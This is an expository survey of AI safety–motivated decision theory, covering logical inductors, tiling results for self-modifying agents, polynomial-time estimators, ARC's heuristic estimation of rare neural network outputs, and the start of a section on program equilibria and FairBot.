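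Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the prover has published "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

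The logical induction criterion relaxes the standard set by an old argument for the laws of probability. According to that argument, anyone who violates the laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem the bettor doesn't can also guarantee a profit, so only a bettor who knew all of logic would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against bookmakers whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time.

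### How the program sets its prices

The program has to defeat infinitely many traders, and it does so by combining them into one:

1. *List the traders.* No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program when it has used up the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If there is no valid order by then, the trader does nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list.
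2. *Cap their budgets.* For each trader and each budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, the algorithm makes a version that can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It shrinks the version's orders when they might overspend the budget. Without this cap, the losses of a reckless trader could hide the gains of a clever one.
3. *Combine them.* On day n the algorithm adds up the orders of the first n traders in all their versions, after multiplying the orders of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so this combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, one of its capped versions does too. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so the combined trader would also exploit the market.
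4. *Set the prices.* The algorithm looks for rational prices at which the combined trader's order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

If step 4 succeeds every day, the combined trader's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

Suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader wants to buy at the current price, but never above $1, and lowers it by the number the trader wants to sell, but never below $0. The trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so the rule is continuous too, and by the theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it cannot gain in any world.

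Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding these prices, but approximate ones are enough. The trader's largest possible gain is at most zero at the fixed point and varies continuously with the prices, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at all prices sufficiently close to the fixed point. Some of those prices are rational, so the program eventually finds a suitable list by testing all possible lists of rational prices one by one. Each test is a finite calculation, because the order involves finitely many sentences, which have only finitely many combinations of truth values.

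The non-constructive theorem is therefore needed only to prove that the search ends. For Christiano's probabilistic reflection principle, a program could never confirm a candidate, because one assignment had to meet infinitely many conditions exactly. In logical induction, each day's prices have to meet only finitely many conditions, within a small error, and the program never has to revise earlier prices.

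### A sentence about its own price

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence χₙ equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below p". With p = 0.8, a share in χₙ pays out exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. A trader that could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price would profit at any price, so no price would be stable. The continuity condition excludes this trader. A permitted trader might order 10 × (0.8 − x) shares at price x, where a negative number means selling. It buys one share at 70 cents, sells one at 90 cents and does nothing at 80 cents, so 80 cents is a stable price.

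In any logical inductor, the price of χₙ on day n tends to p as n grows:

1. Suppose that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days, for some fixed ε > 0. On each of these days χₙ is true, and PA can prove it by recalculating the price.
2. A trader can buy one share on such a day, wait until the prover publishes χₙ, collect $1 and start again. It never risks more than $1 at a time, and its gains have no limit.
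3. If the price is above p + ε on infinitely many days, χₙ is false on those days, and a trader can gain by selling.
4. No efficient trader exploits a logical inductor, so neither case can occur.

The full proof replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual ones. Christiano's assignment also gave such a sentence probability p, but with an infinitesimal error. The inductor's price differs from p by an ordinary number that shrinks over time, and anyone who knows the price can calculate whether χₙ is true. With p = 0.8, the price is so close to 80 cents that an efficient trader cannot predict whether it will fall above or below. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ also comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again.

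### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their guarantees from the absence of an exploiting trader. Most concern the price on day n of φₙ, the nth sentence in a sequence that an efficient program can write out. If every φₙ is a theorem, this price tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although PA can prove this only for each input separately. If φₙ is the sentence that the program outputs one of these on input n, its price on day n still tends to 1, even if running the program would take vastly longer.

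*Calibration.* Suppose PA eventually settles every φₙ, and the price of φₙ is close to 80% on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true sentences among the φₙ priced on those days converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, the market can look badly calibrated for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the sentences in each group are all true or all false depending on an unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50% is then sensible for each sentence, but a billion sentences in a row can turn out true. The average error tends to zero if an efficient program can learn each result before the market has to price the next sentence.

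*Beliefs about its own beliefs.* For any interval from a to b and any margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that:

- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside it by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

This is close to Christiano's principle, except that the errors vanish over time instead of being infinitesimal. Logical induction is therefore nearly the computable version that his collaborators lacked in 2013.

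*Trust in its future beliefs.* The price of φₙ on day n is approximately the price that the market expects it to have on a chosen later day m. Roughly speaking, the market also satisfies

Pₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ≥ p, up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

Conditional on its later probability for φₙ being above 95%, a logical inductor would give φₙ a probability of at least about 95% now. This resembles the soundness schema, with a high future probability in place of a proof. However, the property cannot hold for every sentence if the threshold is sharp. Let φₙ be equivalent to "Pₘ(φₙ) < 0.5", where Pₘ(φₙ) is the later probability of φₙ. If that later probability is at least 0.5, then φₙ is false, so its probability under that condition should be near 0, but the property would require at least about 0.5. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold, which gives little weight to later probabilities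 only just above the threshold p. The proof of Löb's theorem needs exact implications, and the theorem provides only approximate ones.

The probabilities the market assigns to PA's consistency are limited in a similar way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the market assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. But its probability for "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the limit, because PA can neither prove nor refute that statement. An agent with these beliefs could rely on PA for any fixed length of time without being certain that PA is safe forever.

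*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) says that logical inductors have "strong trust in their own reasoning process". The theorems support this claim for later prices in the same market, but they don't cover actions.

### What it costs

The prices for any day are computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". Even if the program tried only whole numbers of cents, 20 sentences would give more than 10⁴⁰ lists of prices to search, and it might have to check each list against about a million combinations of truth values. The paper gives no definite running time, because this depends on the order in which the program lists traders and prices. An agent also cannot make the program concentrate on the one sentence that matters for a decision.

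It is even harder to say when a guarantee starts to apply. The combined trader gains less than $1, and all the other versions in it together lose at most $2. So the version of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, this limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If that trader earns a dollar a day from a mistake the market makes, the proof allows the mistake to continue for more than 10³⁰ days.

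A better algorithm could reduce this number, but no algorithm can provide a general deadline. Suppose that a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. This program would let us decide whether any φ is a theorem, by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If φ is a theorem, this search succeeds.
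2. Look for some ε and some day after the deadline for ε on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If this search succeeds, φ is not a theorem. If φ is not a theorem, its price tends to a number below 1, so the search succeeds for a small enough ε.

One of the searches always succeeds, but provability in PA is undecidable, so the supposed program cannot exist. The limiting probabilities are therefore only limit-computable, although each day's prices are computable. A designer who installed a logical inductor in a reactor controller would know that its beliefs become reliable but would have no general way to calculate when. Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation but give up some of the guarantees.

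### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

An agent that considers building a successor has to compare its own future choices with those of another program. Sam Eisenstat proved a first result about such comparisons for logical inductors. His agent chooses 0 or 1 every day, and a known, computable function gives the utility of each infinite sequence of choices. Later choices affect this utility less and less, so Eisenstat rescales it to keep each day's choice significant. The agent takes the action with the higher expected utility according to its inductor.

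Let B be any efficient program that writes out a list of actions. The theorem says that for any fixed number k, the expected gain from letting B make the next k choices tends to zero or to something negative. In the long run, the agent sees no advantage in handing over to B for k days. The proof proceeds one day at a time:

1. For k = 1, the agent already takes the action that it expects to be better, so B's action cannot look better.
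2. Suppose that the result holds for k days, and imagine a day on which B has just made k choices. On that day the agent would expect its own next choice to be at least as good as B's.
3. An inductor's present expectations approximately equal the expectations that it expects to have later. So the agent already considers "B for k days, then me" at least as good as "B for k + 1 days, then me".
4. By supposition, it considers "me throughout" at least as good as "B for k days, then me". The result therefore holds for k + 1 days.

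The theorem covers very few successors. The agent must be able to work out in advance exactly what B will do, so B has to write out its actions without looking at the environment or at the inductor's prices. This excludes even a reactor controller that reads a thermometer, as well as the successors in the original problem, whose actions the agent cannot predict.

The argument also works only for a fixed number of days, k. Each additional day relies on another approximation, which eventually becomes accurate. If k grew with n, the argument would keep relying on new approximations, and there might never be a day on which all of them were accurate enough. An agent could then be sure that it would reach a distant goal if it kept working towards it, but not start because it wasn't quite sure that it would continue at every step.

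The proof assumes that the agent learns to value "whatever I choose" as highly as the best specific action, even after B has made some of the recent choices. This assumption fails in some hostile environments. Suppose the environment simulates the agent and gives utility 0 to the action the agent takes and 1 to the alternative. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I choose", but it cannot tell which action it will take, so it expects about 1/2 from each specific action. Even in ordinary environments, an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes, and rewriting its own program is likely to be one of them, so a false belief that a rewrite would be disastrous, or harmless, could persist indefinitely.

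Eisenstat's agent can avoid some of this difficulty because it knows the function from actions to utility, so it can work out afterwards what another choice would have achieved. This works only if the environment contains no one who predicts the agent and acts on the prediction. Without such a function, the agent has to estimate utility conditional on a sequence of actions, which requires dividing by the probability of that sequence. If the agent makes twenty unpredictable choices between two actions, each sequence has a probability of about one in a million. An error of one in a million in the numerator then changes the estimate by about 1, the full range of utilities from 0 to 1.

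Memory causes two further problems. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to all sentences and does not single out the ones that describe its own situation. Eisenstat's proof therefore gives every trader a list of the agent's past actions, so that the traders can find the right sentences to bet on. And if the agent forgets some of those actions, it will later judge with less information than it has now, so it can no longer rely on what it expects its later judgement to be.

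### An agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself

Demski and colleagues instead begin with an agent that has no computational limits. In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which fix the policy's actions in response to particular later observations. Every self-modification has a corresponding pretence, an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing.

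The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. The predictor asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives the agent $100 if it lands tails, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays on heads gains $45 on average. An ordinary agent refuses to pay once it sees heads, because paying can no longer benefit it. Before the toss, it therefore has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it has no such reason to modify itself.

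One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. However, the agent has settled every future action in advance, so it has no later decision to trust.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, remembers nothing of the first press, and knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with probability q, pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars on average and pressing red is worth 5q dollars. It therefore prefers red if q is above 2/3, although two greens would be better. Such an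 agent could gain by modifying itself, so a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude these cases. Demski and colleagues first exclude them by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. They reject the resulting theorem as unsatisfying, because this assumption amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

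Their main theorem uses five more detailed assumptions. Suppose that a reactor controller can either install a fixed rule now, such as "if the alarm sounds, open the valve", or wait and decide when the alarm sounds. The assumptions are:

- *Limited self-modification.* A modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force further modifications.
- *Fairness.* Installing the rule is worth exactly as much as pretending to install it when the later self would follow the rule anyway.
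- *Faith in joint argmax.* Consider the best pair of a present action and a later action. If the agent knows only that its later action will be "the later half of the best pair", whatever that is, it still expects at least the value of the best pair.
- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the later action which looks best on its own is also the later half of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of its decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will follow the rule of UDT 1.0, but it need not know which action the rule will select.

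The theorem then follows in five steps:

1. By fairness, the value of installing the rule equals the value of pretending to install it and later opening the valve.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair of a present action that is not a self-modification and a later action.
3. By faith in joint argmax, this is at most the value of the best present action, given that the later action will be the later half of the best pair.
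4. By action coordination, we can replace this later action with "whatever then looks best on its own".
5. The agent knows that it will do this anyway, so the condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best present action that is not a self-modification.

The controller therefore never strictly prefers to install the rule. Unlike Eisenstat's agent, it reaches this conclusion without predicting what its later self will do. However, the theorem allows ties, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself. The values are all the agent's own estimates, so an agent with mistaken beliefs or harmful goals can also satisfy the theorem.

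Most of the difficulty is in step 3. Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They think this almost violates their requirement that an agent should not have to predict its successor. The assumptions also contain expectations about expectations, so the agent needs accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Christiano's framework could provide these, but it is not computationally feasible. Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches" and do not construct an agent that meets all five assumptions, so none of the four grades applies yet.

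### Putting the two together

Logical induction does not fit updateless agents well, although it looks like the natural way to replace the idealised beliefs with computable ones. An updateless agent acts on the beliefs it had at the start, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so committing to them forever would be foolish. It is also unclear what counts as an observation for an agent that changes its mind by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the full list of the inductor's prices as the observation. But a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced by then, so the agent has no probability for its observation.

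Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction* addresses the second problem by assigning probabilities to these very long sentences so that each day's change in prices is a Bayesian update on learning the new list. The requirements are still too weak, because an inductor can meet them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and then every real change has probability zero. Demski had also worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. The 2025 paper conjectures that a few more coherence conditions would give results that are "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

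*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned online note that cites a manuscript of September 2025, claims to go further. It first proves that if faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε, the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. This proof is sound because the error enters at step 3 and passes through the last two steps unchanged. The note then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from its rewards. It argues that the agent's average preference for modifying itself tends to zero. One version of this argument also requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often.

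The second argument has a gap. The agent learns the value of pretending to modify itself by trying it, but it never actually modifies itself. Fairness makes the true values of the two actions equal, and the note concludes without further justification that the agent's estimates will become equal too. The argument also relies on the coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help. Even a complete proof would leave a serious risk. An average can tend to zero while the agent strongly prefers to modify itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a permanent modification only has to happen once.

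## Can reasoning about unproved mathematics be made cheap?

Logical inductors are too slow to use, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that their theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Three research programmes reduce the computation needed by setting weaker requirements. Vadim Kosoy wants estimates that are good on average over a specified distribution of questions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer require good decisions but not consistent beliefs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit where Paul Christiano returned to the subject, accepts best guesses that a later argument may overturn.

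### The best estimate in polynomial time

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 odds that the number is not prime. You can't test this in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers this size are prime. The number is odd, which doubles the chance that it is prime. It is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The result is about 22%, and at these odds the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%. You would lose, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099, but taking the bet was still reasonable.

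To define the best estimate of this kind, Kosoy borrows from average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard a problem is on typical inputs. For each size k there is a probability distribution over yes-or-no questions, such as "is x prime?" for a random x with k digits. An estimator is a program that runs in time polynomial in k and gives a number for each question. Its error is the average of (estimate − answer)², where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P is *optimal* if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

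error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other fixed power. Squared error rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that a program cannot tell the questions in some group apart and that 22% of them have the answer yes. If it gives them all the estimate q, its average error is 0.22(1 − q)² + 0.78q², which is smallest when q = 0.22.

Cryptography provides a simple example. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can choose a yes-or-no property of x, called a hard-core predicate, that no polynomial-time program can guess from f(x) appreciably better than by tossing a coin. If f never gives two inputs the same output, f(x) determines the answer. Kosoy nevertheless proves that the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator, so a program can estimate the answer optimally without doing any computation on f(x). The example assumes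 that one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. The estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up, and under suitable conditions the estimates are calibrated and those for independent events multiply. However, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one question of each size. For every k, either the program that always answers 0 or the program that always answers 1 makes no error. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as both programs, so its error must be negligible, and rounding its estimates gives the right answer for all large k. It can therefore exist only if a polynomial-time program can solve the problem. No program can solve it when question k is whether the kth program ever stops, so that problem has no optimal estimator.

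Kosoy's main positive theorem uses a weaker standard for "negligible" and covers problems for which a program can efficiently generate questions together with their answers. For the hard-core predicate, the program can choose x first and then compute both f(x) and the property. The estimator generates l⁴ such examples, tests every program of up to l bits on them, and uses the one with the smallest error. The number of programs stays polynomial if l grows only logarithmically. But even l = 20 requires more than 300 billion test runs, because about two million programs must each be tested on 160,000 examples, and very few interesting programs fit into 20 bits. On the four-grade scale, this estimator is feasible in the theorists' sense but far from practical.

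For other problems, Kosoy allows the estimator an "advice" string for each size. An optimal estimator then exists for every problem, because the string can be the best short program. There may be no way to compute the string, so this result shows only that an optimal estimator exists.

The guarantee's main weakness is that it covers an average over many questions. Kosoy deliberately leaves out sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", because there is no time limit within which a bet on them is sure to be settled. A designer who needs to know whether a particular controller is safe would have to treat it as a typical member of some population of controllers.

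### An agent that tests promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not require their agent to assign probabilities to sentences. In each round the agent chooses from a finite list of options, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It can consult a list of programs called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Their criterion has two parts:

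- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The sum of "reward minus promise" over these tests must fall without limit.

So the agent may keep ignoring a generous promise only if it has evidence that the promise is false. The hypotheses may contradict one another, and the agent never has to reconcile them.

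Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π. The sure payment is 0.6 in even rounds and 0.3 in odd rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its sum stays at 0, so the agent's estimate can be lower than this promise only finitely many times. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this hypothesis delivers on average 0.01 more per test than it promises, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it either. The same is true for every promise below 0.5. In the long run, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.6 in even rounds and about 0.5 in odd rounds. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn these amounts, and it can do so only by taking the sure payment in even rounds and betting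 on π in almost all odd rounds.

Running an auction in each round produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another chance.

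This takes much less computation than a logical inductor's search for prices. If every hypothesis runs in time g(t) in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly, so it is feasible whenever its hypotheses are. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet the criterion for all such hypotheses within time g(t) itself.

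Learning can still take many rounds, even if each round takes little compute. Suppose that hypothesis 1 always recommends an option with a certain reward of 0.5, while hypothesis 100 recommends one that yields 0.9. Hypothesis 100 needs more than 0.5 in wealth to win an auction, and with the allowance above, accumulating that much would take more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) reduces this to about six million rounds, but the agent's overestimation then shrinks toward zero more slowly.

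The agent also handles a paradox of self-reference. Option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its own program would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent judges B only by the reward it receives after choosing B, which is always 0, so it learns to choose A almost every time. It needs no belief about what B would have given when it chose A. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current round. However, by the same theorem they can learn almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will cooperate.

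The coverage condition is a serious weakness when some mistakes are irreversible. If a hypothesis keeps promising the reactor controller a reward of 1 for melting the core, the controller must test this promise infinitely often, because each test lowers the sum by at most 1. The theory assumes there is always another round. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a version of their criterion could also make the agent's beliefs become coherent, as a logical inductor's do.

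### Estimates that later arguments can revise

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a habit of mathematicians. When they know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, they provisionally multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur, and they revise the estimate if they notice a connection.

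Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so the first guess for the number of pairs up to N is N/(ln N)². For N = 1,000,000 this is 5,239. Several corrections follow:

| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| Independence only | 5,239 |
| If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too (× 2) | 10,478 |
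| Divisibility by 3 (× 3/4) | 7,859 |
| Divisibility by 5 (× 15/16) | 7,368 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 6,917 |
| Smaller numbers are prime more often | 8,248 |

For example, the correction factor for 3 is 3/4. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that 3 divides neither would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The actual chance is 1/3, which is 3/4 of 4/9, because 3 divides neither only when x leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The true number of pairs is 8,169, so the final estimate is off by only 1%. No step in the table proves anything about twin primes, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many.

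A valid correction can also make an estimate worse. After the correction for 3, the estimate was off by 310, and after the corrections for all larger primes, it was off by 1,252. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good, so someone can mislead it by choosing which true arguments to present.

Such reasoning can also fail completely. It predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, unless one takes into account that one of the two numbers is always even. It predicts with probability 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but there is none, because of a subtle connection between the possible solutions. However, it also predicts infinitely many exceptions to Euler's 1769 conjecture that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power, and mathematicians found one in 1988. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they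 could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the open problems in number theory that Wikipedia lists, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this habit into a program, a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a quantity and any set of arguments and returns a best guess. Given the argument above, a heuristic estimator should immediately raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture. A logical inductor would first have to learn from experience that such arguments predict well. Among other things, a heuristic estimator should also agree with any proof it is given, ignore irrelevant arguments and give estimates that add up correctly. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted, and their best attempt sometimes gave "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

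The difficulty appears even in small circuits. In one circuit with three input bits, the output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate bits is 1. Treating every gate as independent gives each intermediate bit a probability of 3/8 of being 1, so the estimate for the output is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two bits depend on a shared input. An estimator could track such correlations, but a large circuit has far too many to track them all, so the estimator needs a way to select the ones that matter.

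### Do striking regularities have short explanations?

ARC's programme depends on a conjecture that structure of this kind can always be explained briefly. Suppose that a circuit with 100 input bits seems as likely to output 0 as 1, but in fact outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, the difference is far too large to be chance. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives two possible explanations. Parts of the circuit may share inputs, which makes them correlated. Or the output may depend only on the first ten bits, which leaves only 1,024 cases, and an imbalance of 1% among so few could easily arise by chance. An estimator given this fact can check those cases directly.

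A precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, is about reversible circuits, which map different 3n-bit strings to different 3n-bit strings. A random circuit should map about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros to outputs that also end in n zeros. If a circuit did this for none of them, that would be an astonishing coincidence unless its structure explained it. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker accepts a reasonably short explanation for every such circuit, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. Christiano and colleagues had proposed, more broadly, that every true mathematical sentence has a heuristic argument for its plausibility.

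The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes the *matching sampling principle* for neural networks. Under this principle, every network should have an explanation, about as long as its list of parameters, that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The estimator must answer many related questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the average. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answers from the network's structure, but ARC has no formal definition of this word. Another version of the principle requires that a program can find the explanation during training, using no more compute than the training itself.

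The safety motive for this work is to estimate the risk of disasters too rare to find by sampling. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ trials to detect it. Somebody who knew about the three failures could estimate each separately with about a million trials and multiply the results. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* accordingly describes the aim as combining formal verification with research into how networks work internally. One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* preferred a less ambitious programme, which would test and improve the assumptions behind existing methods rather than seek a universal theory. The reply called this probably the best critique of the agenda so far.

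### A test on random networks

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, a researcher says that methods that look inside a network had already beaten naive sampling at estimating rare outputs, and that the team then turned to simpler networks, about which it could prove theorems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network in which each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed function to each sum. In most of the experiments, this function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network with random weights, over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

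With a single sum z that follows the standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who averaged 10,000 random samples would typically be wrong by about 0.006. For a whole network, ARC's method extends the exact calculation approximately:

1. Start with the means and correlations of the inputs, which are known.
2. Calculate the means and correlations of the weighted sums in the next layer.
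3. Estimate how the fixed function changes them, using a formula that treats the sums as close to a bell curve.
4. Repeat this for every layer and read off the mean of the output.

The method can also track correlations among three or more values, which measure how far the sums depart from a bell curve. It leaves out correlations above some order K, much as the first estimate for twin primes left out every connection. In a network with n units per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

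For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is at most about 1/n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, but the experiments with ReLU are consistent with it. At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order correlations.

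The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples would almost never include such an event.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding some redundant ones that a better implementation could avoid. Minor operations take up most of the running time in the existing code, so the method's advantage in seconds is less certain. More importantly, the guarantees apply only to random weights, and training creates structure that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as part structure and part randomness, but leave this to future research.

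Of the three research programmes, only ARC's has a working program that outperforms sampling, and it does so for wide, shallow, untrained networks. The program is feasible to run in practice, but it estimates averages over inputs rather than assigning probabilities to sentences about proofs, so it cannot yet replace a logical inductor in an agent that reasons about its successor.

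## How can programs that read each other's code predict each other by logic?

An agent may have to predict another agent that is trying to predict it. Reflective oracles handle this case, but a program can only approach one in the limit. If agents act on what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove about each other, a short calculation gives their exact moves, and researchers have written a program that does this calculation.

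The usual test is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so ordinary players both defect.

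Now suppose that the players submit programs, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. A player who switches to a different program may then also change the opponent's move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of DefectBot, which always defects, are still an equilibrium, but there are now cooperative equilibria too.

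Game theorists have known about the simplest of these programs, CliqueBot, since the 1980s. It compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. A player who faces CliqueBot gets 2 by submitting a copy of it and at most 0 by submitting anything else. However, two CliqueBots defect against each other even if their code differs only in the name of a variable. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would then have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

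### FairBot

Vladimir Slepnev proposed a more flexible program on LessWrong in 2010. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it FairBot and builds a general theory around it. FairBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If everything PA proves about the programs is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

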